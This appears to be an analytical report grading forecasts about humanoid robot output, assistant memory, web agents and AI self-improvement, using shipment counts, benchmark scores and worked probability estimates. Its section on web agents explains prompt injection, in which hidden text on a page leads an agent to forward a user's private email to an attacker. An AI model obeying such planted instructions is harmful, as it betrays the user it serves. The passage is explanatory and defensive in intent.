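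Some Chinese robots do factory work too. AgiBot says its robots at one electronics plant separate good products from faulty ones with complete accuracy, but it doesn't give the number of attempts. The first workstation took about four months to set up, and later ones took one or two weeks. If that is typical, robots can spread within a factory faster than the slow start suggests.

No maker or research firm publishes the share of humanoid robots' work that people do by teleoperation. When 1X began taking orders for its Neo robot in October 2025, it said that an employee could operate Neo remotely for chores the robot had not learned. Robots sold for data collection often have a human operator because the operator's movements are the data. Figure and Agility describe their industrial work as autonomous, but a buyer should still ask how often a person steps in.

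### Counting the world's humanoids

Research firms agree that the market is growing several-fold a year, but not on its size.

| Count | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Omdia | More than 13,000 | No figure |
| Counterpoint | About 16,000 | More than 22,000 |
| IDC | More than 18,000 | Nearly 25,000 |
| Chinese industry alliance, Chinese makers only | About 20,000 | No figure |
| IT Home | No figure | About 19,100 |

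Fortune (2026) reports Omdia's figure, CNMRA reports the industry alliance's, and TechNode (2026) reports IT Home's. The figures presumably differ partly because firms make different choices about whether to include small robots or robots on wheels, and about whether to count a robot when it leaves the factory or when a customer installs it. Counterpoint's latest total is more than 38,000 robots for January to September 2026.

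The counts differ much more for individual companies. Counterpoint's 2025 figure for Tesla is about five times Omdia's. For the first half of 2026, Counterpoint counted more than 1,100 robots from the Chinese maker Galbot, while IDC counted about 400. UBTECH said it was the only company to deliver more than 1,000 full-size humanoids in 2025 (Shenzhen Development and Reform Commission, *UBTECH leads world in full-size*, 2026), but IDC credited AgiBot with 1,300 (CGTN, 2026). UBTECH's definition excludes remote-controlled machines and robots 160 cm or shorter, which may explain the difference.

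Most of these robots are not doing the work Musk had in mind. IDC found that more than 85% of the 2025 robots went to performances, education, data collection and guided tours. In the first half of 2026, Counterpoint put manufacturing at 13% of shipments and warehouses at 5%, or about 4,000 robots in total. TechNode's figure of more than 70% for "industrial and commercial" use may not conflict with these findings, because "commercial" could include robots that dance in shopping centres. In the third quarter, Counterpoint still described factory and warehouse use as proof of concept. For comparison, China alone made 556,000 conventional industrial robots in 2025.

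Analysts who expected slow growth in the whole market were too pessimistic. In October 2024, ABI Research's *Humanoid Robot Market Value* (2024) forecast that makers would ship 1,000 humanoids worldwide in 2025, but they shipped at least 13,000. Omdia (2024) expected shipments of more than 10,000 a year by 2027 and 38,000 in 2030. Shipments passed the 2027 figure two years early by Omdia's own count, and passed the 2030 figure in September 2026 by Counterpoint's. In April 2025, RoboticsTomorrow's *Humanoid Robots* (2025) gave a baseline forecast of just over 40,000 for 2032, which the industry has probably passed already.

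The revisions continued in 2026, when IDC raised its forecast for 2030 from more than 510,000 humanoids a year in April to more than 750,000 in its first-half report. The analysts' errors do not show that Musk was right about factory work, because they were forecasting sales of all humanoids, including those that greet visitors, but they do show that his failure was a poor guide to the rest of the industry. AgiBot and, by some counts, Unitree each shipped about 5,000 robots in 2025, the number Musk had wanted from Tesla.

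### What a judge could have said in January 2025

Suppose a judge had applied the full procedure at the end of January 2025, using only information that was public at the time. The question is whether Tesla would build at least 5,000 complete Optimus robots between 1 January and 31 December 2025. If Tesla published no figure, the answer would depend on the average of two named independent counts. A separate question is needed for whether the robots did useful work.

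The judge can take the base rate from Mollick's finding that 25% of Kickstarter projects delivered on time, although those projects were much smaller than Optimus. The 30% figure for technology companies would give almost the same answer.

The judge had only a rough starting point and no measured trend. The public had seen a few dozen robots at most, so the judge might assume that Tesla built 50 in 2024. Musk hoped to raise output tenfold a year, which would give 500 in 2025. Reaching 5,000 required a hundredfold rise. If growth had about a two-in-three chance of being within a factor of four of Musk's target (between 2.5-fold and 40-fold), and the errors followed a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the chance of reaching 5,000 was about 5%.

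To combine 25% and 5%, the judge can convert them to odds, multiply these and take the square root, which gives both estimates equal weight:

√(0.333 × 0.053) = 0.13, or a probability of 12%

The base rate already comes from products that companies had promised, so Tesla's plan for 10,000 robots adds little to it. Other evidence pointed to a delay. Tesla had found no suitable parts on the market, it planned a second production design for 2026, and six months earlier Musk had promised only "low production" for 2025. If the judge expects such signs in 40% of projects that reach their volume target and 80% of those that don't, the likelihood ratio is 0.5 and the estimate falls to 6%.

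Musk's record comes last. Five of his promises about volume or deployment had reached their deadlines or been postponed by then:

- 5,000 Model 3 cars a week by the end of 2017, about six months late
- half a million car deliveries in 2020, only a few hundred short
- a million robotaxis in 2020, missed
- a mass-produced robotaxi in 2024, missed
- Optimus at work in Tesla's factories by the end of 2024, postponed

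Counting the car deliveries as a success, his record is one success in five. Combining that record with the 25% base rate, weighted as four cases, gives 22%, which multiplies the odds by 0.86. The final estimate is about 5%.

Several of these inputs are guesses, so the judge should check how much they change the estimate. Lowering the threshold to 3,000 robots raises the estimate to about 8%. With the threshold at 5,000, leaving out the rough growth calculation raises it to about 12%, and counting the 2020 car deliveries as a miss lowers it to about 2%. Musk's "Yes, I think we will" is not a reasonable summary of the public evidence under any of these choices.

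An estimate of 5% is easy to reach when the outcome is already known. The reports of trouble with the hands came out later in 2025, so they can't count towards a January estimate, even if they explain the failure. The same heise online article says that Tesla built a few dozen robots in 2024, which makes the assumed 50 look more certain than it was in January. Knowing the outcome may also have made the guesses about growth and evidence more pessimistic.

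Applying the same base rate and growth assumption to AgiBot provides a partial check. AgiBot announced its thousandth robot in January 2025, so it needed only a fivefold rise to reach 5,000. The calculation gives it a 46% chance before any adjustment for evidence or record. That is reasonable for a company that went on to succeed, although hindsight also affects the choice of AgiBot as the test.

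The judge could have made a seemingly stronger case against Tesla's target by citing ABI Research, because the target was five times the firm's forecast for the entire world. The conclusion would have been correct, but ABI's forecast was too low by a factor of at least 13.

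## The forecast of assistants that never forget

Suleyman's forecast about memory was much more accurate than Musk's about robots. By the end of 2025, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft all offered assistants that could use earlier conversations. Suleyman had also talked about assistants that never forget, which none of these companies offered.

### Several versions of one forecast

Suleyman gave the most careful version of the forecast on 2 October 2024, at an event held by the investment firm Madrona. He was "pretty sure" that within 18 months, by early April 2026, AI would have "very, very good memory, if not infinite and perfect", according to Madrona's automatic transcript, *IA Summit 2024 Fireside Chat*. "If not" can mean "perhaps even" or "though not". He probably meant "though not", because he went on to say "but very good ability to retrieve over arbitrary documents".

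Later that month he was "really confident" that memory would be "done" in 2025, according to Masters of Scale. This moved the deadline forward by three months and removed the doubt about quality. He also told the BBC that assistants with "really good long-term memory" were about a year away, the Ghanaian news site MyJoyOnline reported. His November interview with Times Techies covered the prototypes with near-infinite memory. *Mustafa Suleyman on AI with Infinite Memory*, an article based on that interview, mentioned "a potential launch as early as 2025", a forecast that no outcome could refute.

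The Masters of Scale version is the best one to judge because it makes a firm claim and names a year. Explaining the forecast, Suleyman said he was frustrated that a user could have a good conversation, come back several sessions later and have to start again. With memory, the user could ask, "What was that thing I said, like three weeks ago?"

When he spoke, Microsoft's consumer Copilot kept nothing between sessions, according to GeekWire. But ChatGPT had been saving facts about its users since April 2024. If "memory" means only that some assistant keeps something between sessions, the forecast was already true when he made it, and he deserves no credit for it.

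### How an assistant can remember

Companies use the word "memory" for three quite different mechanisms.

One way to help an assistant remember more is a longer context window. The model can use everything in the window when it answers, so no software has to decide what to save. In Understanding AI's *17 predictions for AI in 2026* (2025), Kai Williams gave an 80% chance that the best models' windows would stay at around a million tokens in 2026, or roughly 750,000 English words. Someone who exchanges 5,000 words a day with an assistant would fill that window in five months, and 20,000 emails of 200 words each would fill it more than five times over. Larger windows also cost more to run.

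Stored notes get around that limit by keeping text outside the model. Software saves past chats, or facts taken from them, and searches them when the user asks a question. It copies whatever looks relevant into the context window, and the model answers as if the user had just typed that text. The search usually matches passages by meaning rather than exact words. A separate program turns each passage into a list of numbers, and passages about similar things get similar lists. Some coding agents keep their notes in ordinary text files, which the software developer Reece (2026) considers "fairly transparent".

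When Suleyman compared memory with looking things up on the web, he was describing stored notes. At the Madrona event he hoped to avoid "the challenges of just scaling it through a traditional context window", so crediting him with forecasting an infinite context window nearly reverses his idea.

The remaining mechanism is to keep training the model. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so it behaves differently without looking anything up. But training a separate model for each customer is expensive and takes many examples, new training can damage the model's existing abilities, and nobody can reliably remove a single fact from the weights at a user's request. Suleyman told the Masters of Scale audience that a business needs tens of thousands of examples to make a model follow its style precisely. Few people could supply that many examples of their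 own preferences.

### What the companies released

The products in this table all rely on stored notes, as far as their makers have said. The OpenAI dates come from OpenAI's *Dreaming*, except the launch date of the newest system, 4 June 2026, which comes from Engadget's *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier*.

| Company | Release | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
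| OpenAI | April 2024: ChatGPT saves facts about the user | Paying customers, then free users later that year |
| Google | February 2025: Gemini can refer to past chats | Paying customers, in English |
| Microsoft | April 2025: Copilot remembers details about the user | Consumers, in stages |
| OpenAI | April 2025: ChatGPT also draws on past chats | Paying customers |
| Google | August 2025: Gemini uses past chats automatically | Users in selected countries |
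| Anthropic | August 2025: Claude can search past chats on request | Customers on its dearer plans |
| Anthropic | September and October 2025: Claude builds up its own memory of the user | Business customers, then individual subscribers |
| OpenAI | June 2026: rebuilt memory for ChatGPT | Paying customers in the US, then other countries and free users |

OpenAI's first memory system usually wrote a note only after a strong cue, such as an instruction to remember a trip in July. In April 2025 the company added a process it calls dreaming, which reviews past chats in the background and picks out what may be useful. The 2026 version writes a prose profile of the user, with sections on subjects such as work and travel, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you*. It also updates the profile over time, for example by changing a planned trip to a completed one. Users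 can read the profile and correct it.

Cost helped delay the better system for free users. OpenAI first had to cut the computing power needed to serve them by a factor of about five.

In December 2025, just before Suleyman's deadline, Altman still described "infinite, perfect memory" as something for OpenAI to build. In an interview reported by the technology site VKTR, he said that even the best human assistant can't remember every word a client has ever said, or read every email and document the client has written, but that AI was "definitely gonna be able to do that". He gave no date, so the forecast can't yet count for or against him.

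Both men have a commercial reason to promise a great deal from memory. Suleyman told the BBC that products with good recall would encourage people to spend more time with them and share more of their personal history. Altman's interviewer called memory a potential "moat", or barrier against competitors. A customer whose assistant knows five years of their family and work history would find it hard to switch to another.

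### How researchers test memory

*LongMemEval* (2024), one of the standard tests, appeared in the same month as Suleyman's forecast. It has 500 questions, and the information needed to answer them is hidden in long conversations between a user and an assistant. The longest conversations contain more than a million tokens over hundreds of sessions. The questions test five abilities, shown here with invented examples.

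| Ability | Example |
|---|---|
| Extracting information | The user once mentioned a dog's name. What was it? |
| Reasoning over several sessions | The user bought books on four occasions. How many in total? |
| Reasoning about time | How long after moving house did the user change jobs? |
| Updating knowledge | The user lived in Leeds and then moved to York. Where does the user live now? |
| Abstaining | What is the user's sister called? (The user never mentioned a sister, so the assistant should say it doesn't know.) |

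*LongMemEval* found that the accuracy of commercial assistants and models with long context windows fell by about 30% when they had to remember information across sessions. It also found that software can improve the results by storing each session in smaller pieces, labeling the pieces with the facts they contain, and using any dates in a question to narrow the search.

High scores on memory tests have become harder to interpret. *Memanto* (2026), a paper on memory for agents, warns that as context windows grow, scores increasingly depend on the model's reasoning rather than the memory system. If the whole test conversation fits in the window, the model can read all of it and doesn't need a memory system.

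In June 2026, OpenAI compared its three generations of memory on its own tests. ChatGPT correctly recalled 41.5% of facts with the 2024 system, 67.9% with the 2025 system and 82.8% with the new one, according to The Decoder. Its score for respecting users' preferences rose from 31.4% to 71.3%. On questions whose answers change over time, it scored 75.1% with the new system, up from 52.2% with the 2025 system.

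These are large improvements, but someone who relies on several facts at once will still notice gaps. If an answer depends on three facts and the assistant recalls each one independently, the chance of getting all three right was 31% with the 2025 system and is 57% now. OpenAI designed, ran and marked the tests itself. If it tested the newer memory systems with newer models, some of the gain comes from the models rather than the memory systems.

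### Typical mistakes

Using outdated facts is the easiest mistake to recognise. In OpenAI's example, a user at home in California asks for a takeaway that is still open, and ChatGPT recommends places in Singapore because the user once travelled there. Missed updates have a similar effect, such as when a user says she has changed jobs but the search finds an older chat that describes her previous job in more detail.

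A memory system can also mix up facts about different people. Someone who asks several questions about a friend's diabetes may later get sugar-free recipes. Prose profiles are probably more prone to this than lists of separate facts, because condensing many conversations into a few sentences can omit whom each fact was about.

An assistant can leak private information even when its memory is accurate. An assistant that knows about a user's divorce should not mention it in a draft email to her employer. *LongMemEval* would not detect this, because answering its questions requires the stored information, and volunteering too much doesn't lower the score. OpenAI's tests cover some of the problem, since OpenAI counts requests not to bring a person up again as preferences. Most users never make such a request, though, because they don't expect the subject to come up.

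Even a perfect score on questions with one correct answer wouldn't show whether an assistant can handle ten years of contradictory remarks, whether a deleted memory is really gone, or whether a malicious web page could plant a false one. It also wouldn't show whether people get more done with the assistant's help.

### Was the forecast right?

The answer depends on the stage of arrival and on what counts as memory. The table gives the position on 31 December 2025.

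| Stage | An assistant that uses earlier conversations | An assistant that never forgets |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype | Yes | Suleyman said that Microsoft had one |
| Public demonstration | Yes | No |
| Limited preview | Yes | No |
| General availability | Yes, for paying customers | No |
| Reliable performance | No, if the standard is 99% | No |
| Wide use | Probably | No |

The case for "met" rests on Suleyman's own explanation. He wanted a user to be able to return to a conversation from three weeks earlier, and by the end of 2025 four large companies sold products that could do this. Microsoft's came out about six months after he spoke. A product can be generally available even if users have to pay for it.

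The case for "not met" depends on the word "done". OpenAI admitted in June 2026 that its previous version of dreaming "was never sufficient as a standalone memory system", and by the company's own measure that year's product failed to recall about a third of the facts it should have. Suleyman himself told the Madrona audience that AI products have to work 99% of the time before people will adopt them widely. That was too strict for adoption, since OpenAI now applies memory to hundreds of millions of users, but it is a reasonable standard for calling memory "done".

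Between April 2024 and June 2026, the share of facts that ChatGPT failed to recall in OpenAI's test fell from 58.5% to 17.2%. If it kept falling by the same proportion each year, it would reach 1% in about 2031. Three measurements are far too few for a reliable extrapolation, but they suggest that Suleyman was years too early about when the work would be finished, though he was right about when people could buy the product.

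His more cautious forecast at Madrona holds up better. The same products were on sale in April 2026, but "very, very good" is so vague that one judge might accept a recall rate of 68% and another might not. His success would be clearer if he had named a rate.

By the end of November 2024, a judge could have seen that the forecast of memory between sessions had better support than the forecast of an assistant that never forgets. Suppose the question was whether Copilot would have memory between sessions, on general release in the US, by the end of 2025. The judge would start from the 30% base rate for technology companies. ChatGPT already had a simple version of the feature. If the judge guessed that a rival already sells something similar for 80% of products that arrive on time and 20% of those that don't, the likelihood ratio would be 4 and the estimate would rise to 63%. No rival had anything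 similar to an assistant that never forgets, and the only evidence for one was a remark about prototypes that nobody outside Microsoft could check.

### Can an agent learn on the job?

Remembering that a customer wants invoices in euros is useful, but a good employee also gets better at the work. One of the nine open forecasts in State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) is that an agent will fail half as often on new tasks after a month of working for customers, with no upgrade to its model. State of AI Report will assess the forecast in 2027.

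This is a much better question than whether memory will be "done" because it specifies a quantity, a period and a deadline. Its focus on new tasks also excludes an agent that merely stores the answers to old ones. The condition about upgrades is meant to prevent a company from switching to a stronger model and attributing the improvement to experience.

The forecast still has some gaps. A company could train the existing model further on the customer's work, which some people would call an upgrade and others learning. Engineers could also spend the month improving the agent's tools and instructions, in which case the improvement would come from what the engineers learned, not the agent. And because the forecast is about "an agent", one success would be enough to fulfill it, even if a hundred other agents didn't improve.

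A fair trial would give the agent the same new tasks twice at the end of the month, once with everything it had stored and once with an empty memory. The model and tools would be identical both times, so any difference would come from what the agent had stored. The trial would also need enough tasks, and more of them if the agent already fails rarely. It would take about 80 tasks under each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 40% to 20%, at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a fall from 10% to 5% would take more than 400.

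The closest evidence so far comes from a coding test. PyTorchKR's *AI 현황 보고서(State of AI) 2026* (2026), a summary on a Korean developers' forum, reports that GLM-5.1, a Chinese model, improved from solving 52.5% of 100 problems from SWE-bench Verified to 65.5% after changes to its tools, its feedback and the information in its context window. The model's weights stayed the same. Its failure rate fell by 27%, from 47.5% to 34.5%, which is a little over half the target reduction. The experiment shows that an agent can improve a good deal without a new model. But the gain did not come from a month of work for a customer, and with only 100 problems it is uncertain by several percentage points.

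The improvement in OpenAI's memory scores came closer to the required size, since the share of facts ChatGPT failed to recall fell by 46% between the 2025 and 2026 systems. But OpenAI's engineers achieved this by redesigning the software over about 14 months, and a system that remembers more about a user doesn't necessarily fail less often at new work.

Of the 18 research predictions the report has graded since 2018, 10 were hits, which gives a base rate of 56%, though the report grades its own predictions. The most similar one, a 2023 prediction that self-improving agents would far outperform existing systems in a complex environment, was a miss. A judge might guess that 40% of predictions that come true, and 80% of those that fail, start out with no published result of the required kind. The lack of such a result would then halve the odds of a hit and lower the estimate to 38%. The estimate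 should rise considerably if a company publishes a month-long trial that includes a comparison with an empty memory, even if the failure rate in that first trial falls by only a third.

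## The forecast that agents would do office work on the web

On 21 January 2025, Kevin Weil told Axios there was "no question" that agents would be able to fill in forms and book restaurant tables. His company, OpenAI, released an agent for this kind of work two days later. Weil was almost certainly describing a product that OpenAI had already built, so he took little risk in predicting that it would exist.

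Altman's forecast was larger and vaguer. He wrote that "we may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'" that year, and that they might materially change what companies produce. An agent could book restaurant tables without changing any company's output, so the two forecasts should be judged separately.

### How a web agent works

Operator, the agent OpenAI released that week, used websites through the same buttons, menus and text boxes as people do. OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) describes the process. The software sends the model a screenshot. The model reasons in words about what to do next, using the current and earlier screenshots and its past actions, and then clicks, scrolls or types. A new screenshot shows whether that worked, and the cycle repeats until the model decides that it has finished or needs the user.

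To book a table, the agent might click on the date box, see that a calendar has opened, choose Friday, and see in the next screenshot that the restaurant is full. OpenAI trained the model to hand control to the user for logins and CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out automated visitors. The model also requests confirmation before it submits an order or sends an email.

OpenAI tried eight requests ten times each and published the results.

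| Request | Successes in 10 attempts |
|---|---|
| Look up bear habitats and summarise three linked articles | 10 |
| Put a shopping list into a to-do app | 10 |
| Make a playlist of popular songs from the 1990s | 10 |
| Check a shop's offer on a particular soft drink | 9 |
| Find a London concert hall, with hints about the site's filters | 8 |
| Format a short text in an unfamiliar editor | 4 |
| Find the same concert hall without the hints | 3 |
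| Find an energy-efficient house in Seattle within a budget | 3 |

The average means little, because OpenAI chose the requests to illustrate strengths and weaknesses. The two concert hall requests are more informative, since they differ mainly in wording. With only ten attempts at each, a gap that large would appear about 7% of the time even if the hints made no difference. But if the hints did matter, users would have to learn how to phrase requests for each website, and many would find it easier to use the website themselves.

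### Releases and users

The launch details below come from OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025), *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) and *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026). Those for the Atlas browser come from BGR's *OpenAI Has Already Discontinued Its Controversial ChatGPT Atlas Browser*, and those for dots from PYMNTS's *OpenAI Wants to Connect Dots AI Agent to New Users* (2026).

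| Launch | Product | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Operator | US subscribers to the Pro plan |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent, which replaced Operator | Paying customers, but not at first in most of Europe |
| October 2025 | Atlas, a web browser with ChatGPT built in | Mac users, until OpenAI retired it in 2026 |
| July 2026 | ChatGPT Work, for longer projects across a user's apps and files | Paying customers on the web, everyone in the desktop app |
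| September 2026 | Dots, assistants that can run around the clock | Subscribers to some plans, extended to the $20-a-month plan in December |

ChatGPT agent could also run commands, read pages as plain text and exchange data directly with some other programs. The Information reported that about 4 million paying users a week used it around its launch, but fewer than 1 million did a few months later. OpenAI halved its forecast of 2025 revenue from agents to $1.4 billion. It also missed an internal goal that 10% of ChatGPT's weekly users would use the agent. Only the 35 million people who paid for ChatGPT had access, and 11% of them used the agent at its peak. That was 0.6% of all 680 million weekly users, so the agent met a 10% target only if OpenAI was counting just paying users.

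The Information's source said people didn't know what to do with a general-purpose browsing agent. The Decoder's *ChatGPT Agent reportedly lost 75% of its users* also cites problems with speed, reliability and security. Automated tasks in OpenAI's Atlas browser tended to stop after a few minutes, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI wants its new tool to do your work for you* (2026). BGR reported that OpenAI found it much harder to persuade people to change browsers than to add features to the ones they already used.

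Microsoft was no further ahead. Suleyman told Bloomberg in December 2025 that Copilot Actions, its web agent, "doesn't always get it right" and was not yet generally available. He expected it to work within six to 12 months, or 18 at worst. He called it "highly likely" that the interviewer would be able to buy Christmas presents with an autonomous agent a year later.

That year is now over. On 13 November 2026 OpenAI launched a digital wallet that lets its Dots AI agents make purchases. Only Pro subscribers in the US can use it, and they must review the items and approve each purchase with a security check such as a fingerprint scan (Steele, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*). Whether Suleyman was right depends on whether "autonomous" allows for a person approving every purchase.

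OpenAI's agents for longer work have grown much faster. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s agents hit 10 million users as ChatGPT Work push accelerates* (2026) reports that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had 5 million weekly users at the end of May 2026, and that Codex and ChatGPT Work together passed 10 million in July. IT之家's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026) reports that the two had more than 35 million by the end of September. That is about 3% of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users, five times ChatGPT agent's peak share.

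Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many of the 35 million use the agents for office work. In June, about 20% of Codex users were "knowledge workers" rather than developers, according to OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026). Twenty percent of 35 million would be 7 million people. The true number is probably higher, because the group of knowledge workers was growing more than three times as fast as the group of developers, and ChatGPT Work is aimed at knowledge workers. But a weekly count includes people who tried an agent once and gave up.

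### Better scores on simple computer tasks

Test scores did not predict ChatGPT agent's decline. OSWorld consists of 361 simple computer tasks, such as adding page numbers to a document. The best score was 24.5% when AI Digest ran its survey, and Operator's model raised it to 38.1% in January 2025. By the end of the year, the best score was 72.6%, well above the median forecast of 60%.

The best agent appeared to match the 72.4% that people score on OSWorld, according to OpenAI, but the human figure predates the update that changed most of the tasks. An agent can do much of the test without using the graphical interface, as Epoch AI points out, so the test requires less skill with images than some forecasters assumed when they predicted slow progress. An agent that is good at typing commands can therefore score well on OSWorld and still struggle with a shop's website, where it has to click.

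An average score near 73% is also far from the 99% that Suleyman considers necessary. The failure rate on OSWorld fell from 75.5% to 27.4% during 2025, a factor of 2.8. If it kept falling by that factor each year, it would reach 1% in early 2029. Two scores are too few for a reliable extrapolation, and faulty questions may put 99% out of reach on this test. Still, that date is consistent with Suleyman's view in October 2024 that such reliability was "a few years away".

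### Why coding agents spread first

Coding agents gained regular users during the same months. By early September 2025, Anthropic's Claude Code was earning money at a rate of more than $500 million a year, and its use had grown more than tenfold in three months, according to a company statement quoted by the AI Futures Project.

Axios explains that programming suits agents because it is mostly text, comes in separate pieces and gives quick feedback. A coding agent can run a program's tests, read the error message and try again, but an agent looking for a house has no similar way to check whether the buyer will like the kitchen. Aaron Levie, who runs the cloud storage company Box, told Axios that other office work was "10 times messier" than programming.

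The time it takes to check and repair an agent's work matters too. Suppose a task takes a person *m* minutes. Giving it to an agent and checking the result takes *c* minutes, and after a failure the person spends *r* minutes undoing the damage and then does the task by hand. If the agent succeeds with probability *p*, the person spends an average of *c* + (1 − *p*)(*m* + *r*) minutes. The agent saves time only if

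*p* > (*c* + *r*) / (*m* + *r*)

| | Booking a table | Changing a program |
|---|---|---|
| Time to do it by hand (*m*) | 3 minutes | 240 minutes |
| Time to delegate and check (*c*) | 2 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Time to undo a failure (*r*) | 10 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Success rate needed to save time | 92% | 16% |
| Average time with an agent that succeeds 70% of the time | 5.9 minutes | 105 minutes |

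The same agent would waste the diner's time and save the programmer more than two hours. The times are invented, but the difference doesn't depend much on exact values. Short chores were therefore a poor choice for an unreliable product. When OpenAI launched Operator, Axios observed that every task in its demonstrations was already easy without an agent.

The formula assumes that the person notices every failure. In programming, automatic tests catch many failures, and a team can usually restore the previous version of its code. But if an agent books a table for the wrong Friday, the diner may not notice until they arrive at the restaurant.

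Some retailers and service providers also ban AI agents, Steele reported. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) adds that shops may block agents by accident, and that payment-screening systems have to learn to recognise an agent's purchase as legitimate. A better model alone can't solve this, because shops decide who may use their sites. Coding agents, by contrast, mostly work on files their users control.

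Malicious pages are a more serious problem. In an attack called prompt injection, someone hides instructions in a web page, perhaps in text that people can't see, and the agent may follow them as if they came from its user. An agent with access to the user's email could then forward private messages to the attacker. OpenAI reported that Operator's model recognised all but one of the injections in an early internal test, but its announcement didn't say how many injections were tested. Even a low failure rate is dangerous, because an attacker can put the same instructions on thousands of pages. Coding agents have this weakness too, since they read web pages and other people's code, but they have less need to use a credit card on unfamiliar shopping sites.

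OpenAI responded partly by keeping people involved. Its agents ask permission before important actions, refuse to make bank transfers and require supervision on sensitive sites. These precautions are sensible, but they increase *c*, the time the user spends on each task, so the agent is less useful for the chores Weil had promised it would do.

Consumers also seem cautious. PYMNTS found that 62% of Americans expect to shop with AI agents at least occasionally within two years, but its chief executive, Karen Webster, thinks they mostly want help with browsing. She compares letting an agent make the final choice to handing a stranger all your keys.

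### Paid freelance work

Success at simple computer tasks is weak evidence that an agent could do somebody's job. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) tested this more directly, using 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for pay, ranging from architectural drawings and animated videos to data analysis. Half had taken the freelancer more than about 11.5 hours. Each agent received the client's instructions and files, and human judges compared its work with the freelancer's. An agent passed if a reasonable client would have accepted its work as at least as good.

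In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, passed on 2.5% of the projects, or six of the 240. ChatGPT agent passed on three. Anthropic (2026), in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, reported a score of 41.3%, or about 99 projects, for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21% in Anthropic's table. With 240 projects, chance could move a score near 41% by about six points either way, so it doesn't explain Claude Fable 5.2's lead of about 20 points.

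Suppose a project takes a professional 11.5 hours, briefing the agent and judging its work takes one hour, and a failed attempt does no damage. By the formula, an agent that succeeds 2.5% of the time would raise the average human time to 12.2 hours, while one that succeeds 41.3% of the time would cut it to 7.8 hours. Under these assumptions, the best agent went from adding to the human time to saving about a third of it in thirteen months, although it still failed on most projects. The real saving is probably smaller, because agents tend to do better on shorter projects.

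Most of the projects in the index require the agent to produce files rather than navigate unfamiliar websites, so it isn't a test of web agents in particular. Mazeika and colleagues also left out jobs that involve talking with the client or working in a team, though these activities take up much of an ordinary office day. On more routine office work, agents are still inconsistent, as Li and colleagues found when they repeated the same tasks.

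There is less evidence from real offices. OpenAI claims that ChatGPT Work cut its finance team's month-end accounting and forecasting from days to hours, and helped Zapier, a customer, find potential sales worth at least a million dollars. Both examples come from the launch announcement, and neither includes a comparison group or an error count. They show that some teams find the agents useful, but not how much the agents change a typical company's output.

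### Did agents join the workforce?

A year after Altman's post, the computer scientist and writer Cal Newport judged in *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?* that the forecast had failed. He described ChatGPT agent spending 14 minutes failing to choose a value from a drop-down menu on a property website. He argued that no other kind of work had agents equivalent to those for coding, and that "we actually don't know how to build the digital employees" that companies had promised. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, also thought the industry had predicted too much, and preferred the phrase "Decade of the Agent".

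Newport was right about general web agents. His argument is weaker on coding agents, which he treats as having already existed in "previous years". Anthropic released Claude Code in February 2025, and OpenAI released its Codex agent that spring. Both came out after Altman made his forecast and within the year it covered, so they should count in Altman's favour.

Altman wrote about "the first" agents and did not say which jobs they would do. By the end of 2025, agents were writing a large share of the code at Anthropic, and companies were paying heavily for them. That is enough to say agents had joined the workforce in one occupation, programming. It is harder to show that they had materially changed companies' output. Revenue shows only that customers expected a benefit, and more code isn't necessarily more output, especially if more of it needs revision.

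| Reading of the forecasts | End of 2025 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Customers can get an agent that fills in forms and makes bookings | Met | Met |
| They can leave such chores to it without supervision | Not met | Not met |
| Agents do a substantial share of the work in at least one occupation | Met, in programming | Met |
| Agents materially change the output of some companies | Probably met, at AI developers | Met, at AI developers |
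| Agents materially change the output of companies in general | Not met | Not shown |

Coding agents don't make Weil's forecast correct, because he was talking about chores. He was right that ChatGPT would be able to do them, but a listener would reasonably have expected an agent worth using, and by that standard his forecast for 2025 was wrong.

Some defenders say the forecasts were right but about a year early. That is reasonable for long office tasks, since ChatGPT Work, the growth to 35 million weekly users and most of the progress on freelance projects came in 2026. It is too generous for web chores, because in December 2026 OpenAI's agents still need approval for every purchase and many shops don't want them. The critics' case has also weakened. Marcus told Newport that the language models behind these agents could never deliver what companies had promised, but ten months later one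 of those models matched paid professionals on two projects in five.

In April 2025, *AI 2027* predicted the split between coding and general agents. It said that personal assistants able to order a takeaway would "struggle to get widespread usage" that year, while specialised coding and research agents began to transform their professions. It also predicted that agents would be impressive in selected examples but unreliable in practice. These predictions described 2025 better than either Altman's or Weil's, and they came from forecasters who expected faster AI progress than almost anyone else.

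## The forecast that AI would improve itself

Programming was the first occupation in which people regularly used AI agents, and it is also how companies build AI. When an engineer uses this year's model to write code for next year's, that is a kind of self-improvement. An AI that designed its own successor without human engineers would be a very different kind, but people often use the same word for both. This section therefore judges four claims separately.

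| Claim | What would establish it | End of 2025 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI helps the people who develop it | They finish comparable work sooner with AI than without it | Probably | Yes |
| AI improves parts of its own code or training | A measured gain in a named part | Yes, by small amounts | Yes |
| AI makes capabilities improve faster | A steeper trend that other causes can't explain | Not shown | Probably, at Anthropic |
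| AI builds its successors with little or no human work | A leading model that AI systems planned and trained | No | No |

Suleyman predicted only that teams would start experimenting with self-improvement in 2025. They did, but the prediction was very safe because researchers at Stanford and Microsoft had already published a small experiment of this kind in 2023.

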